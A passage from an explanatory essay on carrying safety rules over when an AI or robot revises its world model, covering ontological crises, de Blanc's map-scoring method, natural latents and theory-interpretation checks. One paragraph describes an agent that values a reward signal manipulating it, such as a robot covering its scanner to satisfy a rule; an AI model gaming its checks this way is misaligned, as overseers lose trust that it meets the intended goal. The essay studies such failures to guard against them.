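Rules A and B apply to one state at a time, but a specification can also concern a sequence of states, such as "after the gate opens, the robot stops within a second". *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* extends the strict translation to sequences. A sequence in the simplified model is acceptable only if every sequence in the detailed model that matches it step by step is acceptable under the original specification. The paper proves that a controller that meets the translated specification also meets the original one, provided it receives its inputs through the correspondence.

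The theorem requires conditions on actions as well as a good translation of the rules. Any action available in a simplified state must be available in all its detailed counterparts. If an action can lead from a counterpart of one simplified state to a counterpart of another, the simplified model must include that move too. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) makes the same general point, that the relation must constrain how the two systems move, not just which states it pairs. A team that checks only the static rules could therefore have a faithful specification but be unable to transfer its proof.

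### New states with no old counterpart

Under the original definition of near, if a new sensor can report a third value, "fault", the three new combinations of speed and fault have no counterparts in the old model. The "all" formula counts a combination as safe if all its counterparts were safe, which is vacuously true when it has none. The bare formula therefore permits the robot to drive at full speed while its sensor is broken. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* notes the same thing about its buckets, where an empty bucket counts as one in which all the apples are chosen.

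The bare formula permits 8 of the 9 combinations of speed and near. A proper strict translation also requires C(n) to contain at least one state, and it permits 5. The lenient translation also permits 5, because it requires a safe counterpart and the fault states have none.

A tool can easily detect this error, because any new state that the bare "all" formula permits and the lenient formula forbids has no counterpart. *On a Well-behaved Relational Generalisation of Rough Set Approximations* (2016) defines a relation as *serial* if every element has a successor. *Topologies and approximation operators induced by binary relations* (2014) states that, for a serial relation, the set produced by "all" lies inside the set produced by "some". Clarke and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every merged state to come from at least one original state.

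After detecting the fault states, the engineers still have to decide how to handle them. If they forbid all three, the specification forbids even a stopped robot with a faulty sensor. No controller can prevent a sensor from failing, so the verifier would have to reject every controller whose world model includes faults. A more sensible rule is that the robot must stop when near reports a fault, but a fast robot can't stop instantly, so somebody has to decide how long it may take. The old specification doesn't give that time limit, so the engineers should record the new rule as their own.

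## Deriving the correspondence from the two models

So far a person has supplied the correspondence. For example, an engineer decides that "speed" means the higher of the base and arm speeds, and the translation follows by calculation. If a program could work out the correspondence by comparing the two models, an AI system could revise its own world model without waiting for an engineer. Most research on this concerns agents with *utility functions*, which give every state a number that is higher for better states. Rules A and B can be written as utility functions that give permitted states 1 and forbidden states 0.

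### The ontological crisis

In this literature, an agent's *ontology* is its model of the environment. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc says that an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may not be well defined. The agent can't plan until it resolves the crisis, because it can't tell good outcomes from bad ones. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but the quantum model that replaces it may not include atoms.

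Picking a precise scientific variable doesn't remove the risk. *Ontology identification* discusses an agent that has to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This goal is unusually clear, but the agent's representation of carbon atoms may still change.

The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for instance, tries to maximize the values in a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because programmers care about the environment, and an agent that values a signal may manipulate it. For example, a robot whose only rule concerned its scanner readings could comply by covering the scanner.

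He would rather have programmers write a utility function for one ontology they understand. Before anyone switches the agent on, a program would translate that function into every other ontology the agent might adopt.

### Scoring a pair of maps

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend on the new state. A model therefore consists of one transition table T for each action and one sensor table A.

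The method looks for a *stochastic map* φ, which gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are identical apart from labels, φ should map each new state to its old counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. He also looks for a map in the other direction, from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The program chooses both maps so that each model can simulate the other.

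To predict the effect of an action in the new model by way of the old one, the program does the following:

1. It uses φ to translate the new state into old states.
2. It applies the action in the old model.
3. It uses φ⁻¹ to translate the result back.

It then compares this prediction with what the new model predicts directly. It does the same in the other direction and checks whether translated states predict the right sensor symbols.

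The measure of disagreement is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If P is the true distribution and Q the approximation, then

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log₂(P(i)/Q(i)).

The divergence is zero when the two agree and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. If P is certain of an outcome, the divergence depends only on the probability that Q gave to that outcome. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits. Writing 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and adding up the divergences over all starting states, the program minimizes

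Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹),

where x runs over the actions.

Once the program has φ, the value of a new state is the average value of the old states it may stand for, weighted by their probabilities. If φ matches every new state to a single old state with probability 1, this gives the exact preimage translation.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tried the method on one small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

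The program started from random maps and kept making small changes that improved the score, a technique called hill-climbing. It found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. The best map from 10 runs gave the middle columns below. The last column shows how the same map would re-express a different goal, that of standing in the third old cell.

| New cell | Old cells it may stand for | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 3 |
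|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as de Blanc thinks it should. But this goal was easy to keep, because the agent can see the right end and could have kept the goal without a map between hidden states.

Old cell 3 is a harder test. The translated goal sends the agent to new cell 4. That is correct if the programmer wanted the cell next to the right end. If they wanted the third cell from the left, perhaps because it has a charging socket, the agent should go to the middle cell. Both descriptions referred to the same cell in the old corridor, and nothing in either model shows which one the programmer meant.

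De Blanc observes that translating from one corridor to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This holds for the old cells, which each return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85. But the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result. The simulation is also rough. An agent that moves right from new cell 2 always reaches the middle cell, but predicting the move through the old model gives this outcome a probability of only 0.283. No map could make the simulation perfect, because crossing the corridor takes three moves in the old model and four in the new one.

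The averaging also suits goals better than safety rules. If old cell 3 were forbidden and old cell 2 permitted, the strict translation would forbid the middle cell and the lenient one would permit it. De Blanc's method would give it a value of about one half, and an agent with enough to gain elsewhere might enter it. The engineers could instead use φ only to list the counterparts and then translate strictly, but they would need a cut-off for tiny probabilities because the search left a few, including a 0.001 chance that old cell 3 is the left end of the new corridor.

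De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and doesn't claim that it solves the problem. He defines it only for finite models and says it is computationally intractable for large ones. It requires both models to have the same actions and sensor symbols, and he leaves replaced sensors, continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. The limit on sensors excludes the redrawn "near", because the program would treat the new "yes" as having the same meaning as the old one.

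### Ties that the score can't break

More computing power would help with local optima, but not with models that have a symmetry. Suppose the two ends of the corridor looked alike and the agent's only action was a step in a random direction. Reflecting the corridor would not change any predictions, so a map that sent the right end to the left end would score exactly as well as one that sent it to the right end.

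The robot's cell could have the same problem. Suppose the gate and the door open and shut equally often, affect everything else in the same way, and share a sensor that reports only how many of them are open. Swapping gate and door throughout the old model would then leave all its tables unchanged. For any map the program finds, another map that swaps the two would have the same score. The swapped map would turn Rule B into "when door is open, speed is stopped", which could let the robot run with the gate open.

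The names "gate" and "door" would break the tie, but de Blanc's first requirement is that the program ignore labels. This is reasonable for a program that has to compare arbitrary models, since a familiar name may now refer to something else. The engineers can break the tie with a separate sensor on the gate, or by telling the program which variable is which.

A related problem arises in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Analysts can often rotate the factors without changing the fit. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, points out that some indeterminacy remains even when the number of factors is known and the rotation is fixed. He treats the factor model as a minimal version of the generative neural networks that learn representations from data, so agreement on the data may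 not determine the hidden variables in those networks either.

### When the best match is the wrong one

Even a unique best map can be wrong. If the robot's old speed readings came from the wheel counter, the sensor part of de Blanc's score favours a map to base speed over a map to the faster of the base and arm speeds. When only the arm is fast, the second map predicts a "fast" reading, but the counter doesn't give one. The author of Rule A may still have meant the speed of the robot's fastest part.

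More flexible maps make a match easier to find but less informative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) concerns claims that a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Its proof constructs maps, layer by layer, that perfectly reconstruct the algorithm's behaviour from the network's internal states, even when an experimenter intervenes on those states. If such maps exist for algorithms the network doesn't seem to use, finding one is weak evidence that the network and the algorithm share any concepts.

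*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that such a map may be all we can demand if we want to explain one precisely defined behaviour. For a claim about what a system is competent to do, it suggests trying the same algorithm on a new version of the task. The engineers could test a correspondence for the robot's speed in a similar way, by fitting it to logs with the arm folded and checking it with the arm extended, but they would still need someone to say what the right answer was.

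The results can be hard to interpret. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) derives high-level variables directly from low-level measurements, without an expert proposing a candidate model. In an experiment on a small network that tests whether numbers are divisible, one discovered factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the researchers expected to find. Two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32 on the paper's measure of agreement, while the negative controls scored at most 0.14. The low scores might mean that the method missed something, or that the network uses a different strategy, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million.

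### Variables that a successor must be able to recover

Engineers could choose old variables that any reasonable successor will be able to recover, instead of searching for a map after the revision. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when this is possible. A *latent variable* is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain the observed ones. In the paper's setup, two agents have different latent variables but make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂. The two agents can be an old model and its successor.

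Their theorem uses two properties:

- *Mediation*: once the latent variable is known, X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂. The latent variable accounts for everything the two have in common.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable with both properties is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Each chunk of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide no information about the details of a distant one.

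The first theorem is that a variable with mediation determines every variable with redundancy. Suppose a camera and a latch switch each show whether the gate is open. The state of the gate is then part of what their readings have in common. If a new model's latent variables account for everything the readings have in common, they must include the state of the gate, though possibly under a different name.

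Redundancy is also necessary if the guarantee has to hold for every possible successor. A successor could use the camera reading as its latent variable, since that trivially accounts for whatever the camera shares with the switch. The old variable must then be recoverable from the camera reading alone and, by the same argument, from the switch reading alone. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem follows: if the old variable satisfies mediation, it is certain to be a function of the successor's latent variables exactly when it is a natural latent. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they are the same variable up to renaming.

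The first theorem may be the more useful of the two for a safety rule. If an atomic predicate can be determined from each of two sensors on its own, then any successor model whose latent variables satisfy mediation can express it. The predicate doesn't have to explain everything the two sensors share.

The theorem also helps diagnose the merge of gate and door. When access is open, the camera still helps predict the latch switch, because either the gate is open and both sensors show an open gate, or only the door is open and neither does. *Access* therefore fails the mediation condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply. An engineer could discover this from sensor data without reading Rule B.

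### How far the guarantee reaches

Real sensors are never perfectly redundant, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that allows for errors. They measure how closely one variable determines another by *conditional entropy*, the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain about the second when the first is known. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty remain about the old variable when the successor's variable is known.

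In the worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is zero. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low conditional entropy may or may not mean that some function predicts the variable correctly with high probability. For a yes-or-no predicate it does, because the best guess has an error probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits, which is 6% here. But the errors concentrate on coins that are nearly fair. For "near", they would concentrate on people standing about 2 m from the robot, where the verdict under Rule A changes.

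The tolerance covers mediation and redundancy, but the paper states the agreement on predictions as an exact equality. Engineers often revise a model because its predictions were wrong, so the old and new models may not meet this condition. For example, the two models of the robot may agree about every observation while the arm is folded and disagree as soon as it extends. The engineers can still apply the theorem to the observables on which the models agree, but it then guarantees nothing about the cases that prompted the revision.

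Some variables don't qualify as natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell show that two observables have an exact natural latent only if they are independent given some quantity that each determines exactly. A commenter on the earlier post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* asks how the theory handles *synergistic* information, which several parts carry together but none carries alone. The gripper's speed over the floor is an example, because it depends on the movement of both the base and the arm and can't be determined from either encoder alone. The engineers could add an outside camera and then determine the speed from either the camera alone or the two encoders together.

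A weaker kind of natural latent allows for variables that the observables don't fully reveal. In an example from the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, room temperature affects whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goosebumps. Either sign tells you roughly all that the other would about the temperature, but neither tells you the temperature itself. The post conjectures that in such cases there is always a coarser variable that each sign reveals. In this example, that variable is whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. The conjecture's August 2025 proof contained an invalid step, and a new proof appeared in August 2026. Even if the new proof is right, it guarantees nothing for a rule whose threshold differs from the temperature at which the mirror starts to fog.

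Engineers also need to find the natural latents. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to do this in principle, by resampling all the observables at once, each conditional on the others. A specification usually needs several variables, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with many small latent variables, each attached to its own group of observables. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that two ideal models of this kind agree in a weaker sense. Each variable in one model is a function of the other model's matching variable and all of that model's variables attached to larger groups containing the same observables. An engineer might therefore need several new variables to express one old predicate.

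### Rescuing the utility function

None of these methods gives a reason for an agent to go on valuing the counterpart of what it valued before. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article from a wiki about AI alignment, argues that the agent should do so by default. If X turns out to consist of Y, Y takes over X's role in the utility function. The article gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is disordered kinetic energy. They could conclude that heat doesn't exist and that nothing they valued exists, or they could go on valuing heat, now understood as moving particles.

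Arbital addresses its argument for the second response to people who haven't yet decided, and who will probably think it silly to end up valuing nothing because the universe doesn't match their first picture of it. It doesn't claim that logic requires this response, since an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that values kinetic energy, and neither wants to become the other.

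The default gives less guidance when one concept splits into two. If people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, and then discovered that the two were different, they might decide to value both, or the discovery might change how they feel about one of them. They would have to choose, just as an engineer would after finding that "speed" partially denoted two quantities.

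The nearest counterpart can also be a poor choice. Suppose the same people had believed heat was a fluid called caloric and had built a moral theory about the value of caloric. The closest thing to caloric in modern physics might be electricity, but it would be odd to start valuing electricity. Arbital suggests going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the mistaken theory and attaching that feeling to the new model.

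For a safety specification, going back means asking what hazard the rule was meant to prevent. If the author of Rule A measured distance from the base because they believed that the arm never left it, the rule rests on a factual mistake, and translating "within 2 m of the base" into its nearest counterpart would preserve that mistake. The engineers should instead write a new rule based on the original aim of keeping fast-moving parts away from people. Rule B may not rest on such a mistake, in which case they can translate it directly.

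Arbital doesn't settle how much explicit reasoning to discard. People reason badly about morals, which favours starting again from their feelings, but some of their best principles developed partly from mistaken beliefs. The article's example is opposition to slavery, which drew partly on Christian theology. Similarly, an engineer who discards every safety rule with a doubtful premise may lose one that prevents accidents for a reason nobody wrote down.

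## Theory interpretations and conservative extensions as checks

Someone other than the engineer or program that proposes a translation should be able to check it. Logicians have two standard ways to do this. One is to try to prove the translation of every old axiom from the new theory. The other is to look for statements in the old vocabulary that can be proved in the new theory but not in the old one. Software can do much of this work. Both checks find real mistakes, but both can also pass a translation that lets a fast robot arm swing at a person.

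### Theories and their translations

A *theory* is a set of sentences, called axioms, in a formal language. A theory of the robot's cell could have axioms about the moments of a shift, such as "at every moment, speed has exactly one of its three values". The axioms describe how the cell works, so they don't include Rules A and B, which state what the engineers want from it. If Rule A were an axiom, a verifier could prove it without checking the robot's behavior.

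The simplest translation is a *signature morphism*, which maps each symbol of one vocabulary to a symbol of the same kind in another. This covers renaming but not a split, because after a split no single new symbol means "fast". Logicians therefore also let a symbol map to a whole formula. *Theory Interpretation in Simple Type Theory* (Farmer, 1994) gives an example with two theories of order, one written with "≤" and the other with "<". It maps "x ≤ y" to "x < y or x = y". The old axiom "x ≤ x" becomes "x < x or x = x", which is provable because everything equals itself. The translations of the other two old axioms follow from the new axioms.

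The translation leaves "and", "or" and "not" in place. It is a *theory interpretation*, or theory morphism, if it turns every theorem of the old theory into a theorem of the new one. A theory has infinitely many theorems, but Farmer states a standard result that proving a finite list of *obligations* is enough when there are finitely many axioms and symbols. Most of the obligations are the translated axioms. The others matter only if the translation changes what "every" ranges over.

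Suppose the engineers trust the old rules only for a folded arm, so they translate "at every moment" as "at every moment when the arm is folded". Suppose also that the old theory has a constant for the start of the shift and a function that takes each moment to the next. The engineers then have to prove four kinds of statement in the new theory:

1. Every old axiom holds in its translated form.
2. The arm is folded at some moment.
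3. The arm is folded at the start of the shift. (Each constant creates an obligation like this.)
4. If the arm is folded at one moment, it is folded at the next. (Each function creates one like this.)

The last proof fails if the arm can ever unfold, so the engineers find out that their restriction doesn't work. But if the old theory had no function for the next moment, they wouldn't have to prove the fourth statement, and the translation could pass. Rule A would then put no limit on a robot with its arm extended.

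Once the engineers have proved the obligations, they can reuse old results. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) describes a method in which mathematicians prove a theorem once, in a small theory, and then use it in every theory that a morphism leads to. The engineers could do the same with a safety proof. If the old theory described the controller and Rule A was a theorem of it, the translated Rule A is a theorem of the new theory, and they don't need a new proof.

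This also helps with the redrawn "near". The old proof of Rule A used the axiom that near becomes yes only when a person and the base approach each other. If the new theory describes how the arm moves, the engineers can't prove that axiom for the new near, and they can see which step of the old proof fails. But if they change the sensor and keep the old axioms, every obligation is an old axiom word for word, so the check passes.

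### Truth under a change of notation

Checking the axioms is enough only if translation works properly for longer sentences too. In 1992 there were already many logics in use in computing, and Goguen and Burstall (1992), in *Institutions*, wanted to state the requirement once for all of them. An *institution* is a logical system described by its vocabularies, the sentences that people can write in each vocabulary, the models of each vocabulary, and a relation that tells which models make which sentences true. It must also meet the *satisfaction condition*. For any signature morphism φ from an old vocabulary to a new one, any old sentence e and any new model m′,

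m′ ⊨ φ(e) if and only if φ(m′) ⊨ e,

where "⊨" means "makes true". The sentence goes from old to new, but the model goes the other way, so φ(m′) is the new model redescribed in the old vocabulary. Goguen and Burstall's slogan for this is "Truth is invariant under change of notation." They show that first-order logic and several other systems satisfy the condition, and remark that proving it can take some work.

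For the robot, m′ could be a state in which the base is slow and the arm is fast. If φ translates speed as the faster of the two, φ(m′) is the old state in which speed is fast. By the condition, the translated Rule A is true in the new state exactly when the original was true in the old one. This is the exact preimage translation from before, with a guarantee that it works for every sentence in the language. The condition also holds in first-order logic when symbols map to formulas.

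The guarantee covers the translated sentences, but it doesn't establish that φ is a suitable translation. If φ translates speed as base speed, a new state with a fast arm and a stationary base maps to an old state in which speed is "stopped". Rule A then gives matching verdicts for the two states, as the condition requires, even though the arm still endangers the person beside it.

Goguen and Burstall also prove that if e follows from the old axioms, φ(e) follows from the translated ones. They point out that the converse can fail. Suppose φ maps both "gate is open" and "door is open" to "access is open". The old theory doesn't prove that the gate is open exactly when the door is. But φ translates that sentence to "access is open exactly when access is open", which is provable in any logic with "exactly when". The engineers can therefore lose a distinction without failing any obligation, as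 long as no old axiom depended on it.

### Software for the obligations

IMPS, an interactive theorem prover, automates part of this checking. The user lists what each symbol maps to. IMPS checks that the list is well formed and generates the obligations. It then removes any that are instances of theorems it already has and, on request, those it can prove by simplification. If none are left, it marks the translation as a theory interpretation. Otherwise it prints an error message listing those that remain, and the user can try to prove them and run the check again.

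IMPS is no longer under development. In *Translating the IMPS theory library to MMT/OMDoc*, Betzendahl and Kohlhase (2018) set out to save its library by moving it to MMT, a framework for linking theories in different logics. As *A Foundational View on Integration Problems* (2011) explains, a morphism in MMT has to map each old axiom to a proof of the translated axiom, so a translation with an unproved axiom is incomplete. *GATlab* (2024), which describes a newer tool for moving models between theories, likewise requires a proof of each translated axiom before counting an interpretation as preserving validity.

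Another option is Hets (the Heterogeneous Tool Set), which works with DOL, a language for linking theories written in different logics. Keet and Kutz (2017) describe Hets as part of a set of tools that chooses suitable reasoning programs for such theories. In *Distributed Ontology, Model and Specification Language (DOL)*, Kutz and Mossakowski (2018) use Hets to teach interpretations and conservative extensions.

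### Splitting speed again

Treating "stopped", "slow" and "fast" as three separate predicates helps in checking a translation of "speed". The old theory has an axiom that exactly one of them is true at each moment. In the new theory, the base and the arm each have exactly one speed.

An engineer might translate "fast" as "base or arm is fast", "slow" as "base or arm is slow", and "stopped" as "base and arm are both stopped". These translations make the robot both fast and slow when one part is fast and the other is slow, though each seems reasonable on its own. The old axiom's translation is therefore false for two of the nine pairs of speeds, so it can't be proved and the check fails.

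The old theory implied that a slow robot isn't fast, so a controller that kept speed slow near people complied with Rule A. Under the new translation, a controller could drive the base fast towards a person and still keep "speed is slow" true by moving the arm slowly. The engineer can repair the translation by defining "slow" as "base or arm is slow, and neither is fast". The robot then counts as slow exactly when the faster of the two speeds is slow, and the obligation holds for all nine pairs.

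Several other translations pass the same check:

| How the engineer translates "speed" | Does it have exactly one value? | What Rule A permits near a person |
|---|---|---|
| The faster of the two speeds | yes | no fast part |
| Base speed | yes | a fast arm |
| The slower of the two speeds | yes | one fast part |
| Always "stopped" | yes | anything |

For base speed, the translated axiom is the new axiom that the base has exactly one speed. In the last row, "speed is stopped" translates to something always true, while "slow" and "fast" translate to something always false. Rules A and B then hold in every state, so the verifier would approve any controller.

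There are about 134 million ways to decide which of the nine pairs count as stopped, which as slow and which as fast, if the three groups may overlap or leave gaps. Only 19,683 of them, about one in 6,800, satisfy the axiom, and these are exactly the ones that assign one old speed to each pair. The axiom is therefore a useful test of whether the correspondence is a function, but the engineers still have to choose the right function.

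### Emptying a concept to pass the check

In real projects, logicians have to guard against translations similar to "always stopped" for speed, because they use interpretations to prove that a theory is consistent. If someone can interpret a theory in another that has a model, the first theory has a model too.

In *A Modular Consistency Proof for DOLCE*, Kutz and Mossakowski (2011) set out to prove the consistency of DOLCE, an ontology with several hundred first-order axioms about very general concepts such as objects, processes, parts and time. Several weeks of computing had failed to find a model of all the axioms together. They warn that interpreting a theory all at once often succeeds trivially, because one can interpret most of DOLCE's concepts as the empty set. For example, the axiom "every process takes time" is true if there are no processes. DOLCE's designers don't consider models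 with empty categories proper, but a consistency proof alone doesn't exclude them.

Kutz and Mossakowski instead built a model out of small pieces. They divided the theory by hand and showed that each piece could extend the ones before it, and Hets checked that the pieces fitted together where they overlapped. Their first division failed late in the work because the part of DOLCE about how things depend on each other connected concepts they had treated separately. They had to restructure it and start from the lowest concepts in the hierarchy. The case shows that these methods work on a theory of realistic size, though people had to do a good deal of design work before the software could help.

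For a safety specification, engineers can add a test against emptiness that requires the new theory to allow at least one state in which the translated "speed is fast" is true, and at least one for each of the other old values. This test rejects the translation "always stopped", but translating speed as base speed still passes.

### What the axioms leave open

The engineers would have a better test if the old theory had more axioms about speed. Suppose it had an axiom that the motors draw no current when speed is stopped. Translating speed as base speed turns this into "the motors draw no current when the base is stopped". The new theory refutes that, since the arm's motor draws current when the arm moves, so base speed would fail the check. The faster of the two speeds would still pass.

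But a different axiom could rule out the translation they want. Suppose the old theory stated that the wheel counter ticks whenever speed isn't "stopped". Translating "speed" as the faster of the two speeds makes this axiom false, because the arm can move while the wheels stand still. The old axiom was true only while nobody used the arm without driving. Newton's "mass" has the same problem. No theory interpretation can translate it as proper mass or as relativistic mass, since each makes one of the old beliefs false. Scientists and engineers usually revise a model because some of its axioms were wrong. A failed obligation may therefore mean either that the translation is bad or that the new model has corrected a mistake, and somebody has to look at the axiom to find out which.

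The axioms of an old theory can also be weaker than its users assume. SUMO, an ontology of general concepts, has one constant for a moment before all others and another for a moment after all others. Silva Muñoz and Grüninger (2016), in *Mapping and Verification of the Time Ontology in SUMO*, used the program Mace4 to build a model of its time axioms in which the two are the same moment and there are no others. A translation that sent the beginning and the end of time to a single point could therefore have met every obligation. They also found that the axioms allow two moments of which neither comes before the other. It is sensible to look for such unintended models before translating, because a translator can lose any difference the old axioms don't state and still pass the check.

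### Swapping two symbols

A translation can also exchange two symbols that the axioms treat exactly alike. IMPS accepts such exchanges, and mathematicians use them on purpose. One IMPS example swaps "comes before" with "comes after" in a theory of order, which turns the definition of the least upper bound of a set into the definition of the greatest lower bound. Another reverses the two factors in every multiplication in the theory of groups, so a proof that one can cancel a factor on the left also proves that one can cancel it on the right. Farmer presents the check as confirmation that this kind of reasoning by symmetry is valid.

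If the axioms treat the gate and the door alike, a translation that swaps them meets every obligation. The swap is still a serious mistake for the robot, because it turns Rule B into a rule about the door. The same symmetry left de Blanc's search with two equally good maps. A program that compares maps could report the tie, but a tool that checks one translation at a time reports success.

Engineers can prevent the swap by adding an axiom that is true of only one of the two, such as "forklifts enter only through the gate". The swapped translation then requires a proof that forklifts enter only through the door, which doesn't follow from the new theory.

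### Additions that prove nothing new about the old vocabulary

A theory interpretation guarantees that the old theorems survive. Engineers also need to know whether the new theory has gained theorems about old matters, because a verifier can use these in a safety proof. A theory that includes all the old axioms and adds more symbols or axioms is an *extension*. There are two definitions of a *conservative* extension:

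- In the proof-theoretic definition, every sentence in the old vocabulary that the new theory proves was already provable in the old theory.
- In the model-theoretic definition, every model of the old theory becomes a model of the new one when we add suitable meanings for the new symbols and leave the old ones alone.

*A General Method for Safely Overwriting Theories in Mechanized Mathematics Systems* (Farmer, 1994) calls extensions of the second kind "safe" because they preserve models as well as consistency. An extension that meets the model-theoretic definition always meets the proof-theoretic one. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) notes that the reverse isn't true in general for any of the standard logics it surveys.

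The gap comes from facts that the language can't express. Suppose an old theory of factory cells has the axiom that every cell has an entrance, and a new one adds that every cell has both a gate and a door among its entrances, and that no gate is a door. A cell with a single entrance is a model of the old theory, but no choice of gates and doors makes it a model of the new one. A language without counting can't express "has only one entrance", so the added axioms prove nothing new in the old vocabulary. In a language with counting, they prove that every cell has at least two entrances.

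For a finite list of variables like the robot's, the definitions agree. Engineers can apply them to the split if they keep "speed" in the new theory and add base speed, arm speed, and an axiom that speed is the faster of the two. If we ignore how states change over time, the extension is conservative because every old state can be extended. A stopped robot corresponds to one pair of new speeds, a slow robot to three and a fast robot to five, so the 24 old states become 72. Engineers also don't have to rewrite Rules A and B, because "speed" is still in the theory.

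In a theory that starts with base speed and arm speed, the axiom is a definition, because it gives speed exactly one value in each state. Kutz and Mossakowski call such an extension definitional. Definitions are always conservative, so a team can accept them by their form, without proving anything about the rest of the theory. But "speed is the slower of the two" is also a conservative definition, so conservativity doesn't distinguish good definitions from dangerous ones.

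### An axiom that assumes part of the safety case

Suppose an engineer also adds the axiom "no part moves fast while the gate is open", which uses a new word, "part", and looks like a fact about the machinery. Together with the definition of speed, it implies that speed is not fast when the gate is open, which the old theory didn't prove. Four of the 24 old states have the gate open and speed fast, and these can no longer be extended.

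Rule B forbids eight old states: the four just mentioned and four in which the gate is open and the robot is slow. The new axiom therefore makes half of Rule B true by assumption. A verifier that uses the axiom only has to show that the robot isn't slow while the gate is open, whatever the controller does about fast motion. The axiom may be justified if an interlock really limits the motors, but then the safety case depends on the interlock, and somebody should inspect and test it.

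Farmer mentions a quick way to show that an extension is conservative, which is to interpret the new theory back in the old one while leaving the old symbols unchanged. The engineers could interpret base speed as speed and arm speed as "always stopped". The definition "speed is the faster of the two" then becomes "speed is the faster of speed and stopped", which the old theory proves. Under the same interpretation, the gate axiom becomes "speed is not fast when the gate is open", which it doesn't prove. (A failed attempt isn't conclusive, since another interpretation might work, but here the four lost states settle it.)

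Checking conservativity over the original theory can miss a new assumption about the arm. Suppose the engineer adds "the arm never moves fast". By the same calculation, this translates back to "stopped" isn't "fast", so the extension is still conservative. Every old state is still possible, because any fast motion can be attributed to the base. Yet the verifier can now ignore cases where the arm moves fast, which may have been the whole reason for splitting speed. The original theory has no term for the arm, so a comparison with it can't reveal a new claim about the arm. To catch this assumption, the engineers have to compare each addition with the theory just before it was added, which already includes arm speed but doesn't prove that the arm never moves fast.

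*Did I Damage my Ontology?* (Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, 2006) gives an example of such a sequence. An ontology requires every web service to have a provider, an input and an output. A developer adds a new kind of service that takes an integer and an array, and this is conservative over the original. She then adds that the new service also takes a user ID, which is neither an integer nor an array. This is not conservative over the previous version, because it rules out a service of the new kind whose inputs are all integers or arrays. Ghilardi and colleagues propose that a tool should report a description that an addition makes impossible in this way, which they call a *witness concept*. For the robot's gate axiom, the witness would be "gate open and speed fast".

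A non-conservative extension isn't necessarily a mistake. Silva Muñoz and Grüninger repaired SUMO by adding axioms that the first moment comes before the last and that all moments lie on one line. They made these additions deliberately non-conservative, because both statements should have followed from the old theory but didn't. Engineers might likewise learn something true about the gate and want to use it. The check then shows that the theory has a new consequence in the old vocabulary, and the engineers have to supply the evidence for it.

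### How hard it is to decide

For the robot, a program can test conservativity by trying all nine pairs of speeds for each of the 24 old states. Large ontologies need a better method. They are often written in *description logics*, restricted languages for defining categories and relations. The restrictions let a program decide whether one category falls under another, but deciding whether an extension is conservative is often much harder.

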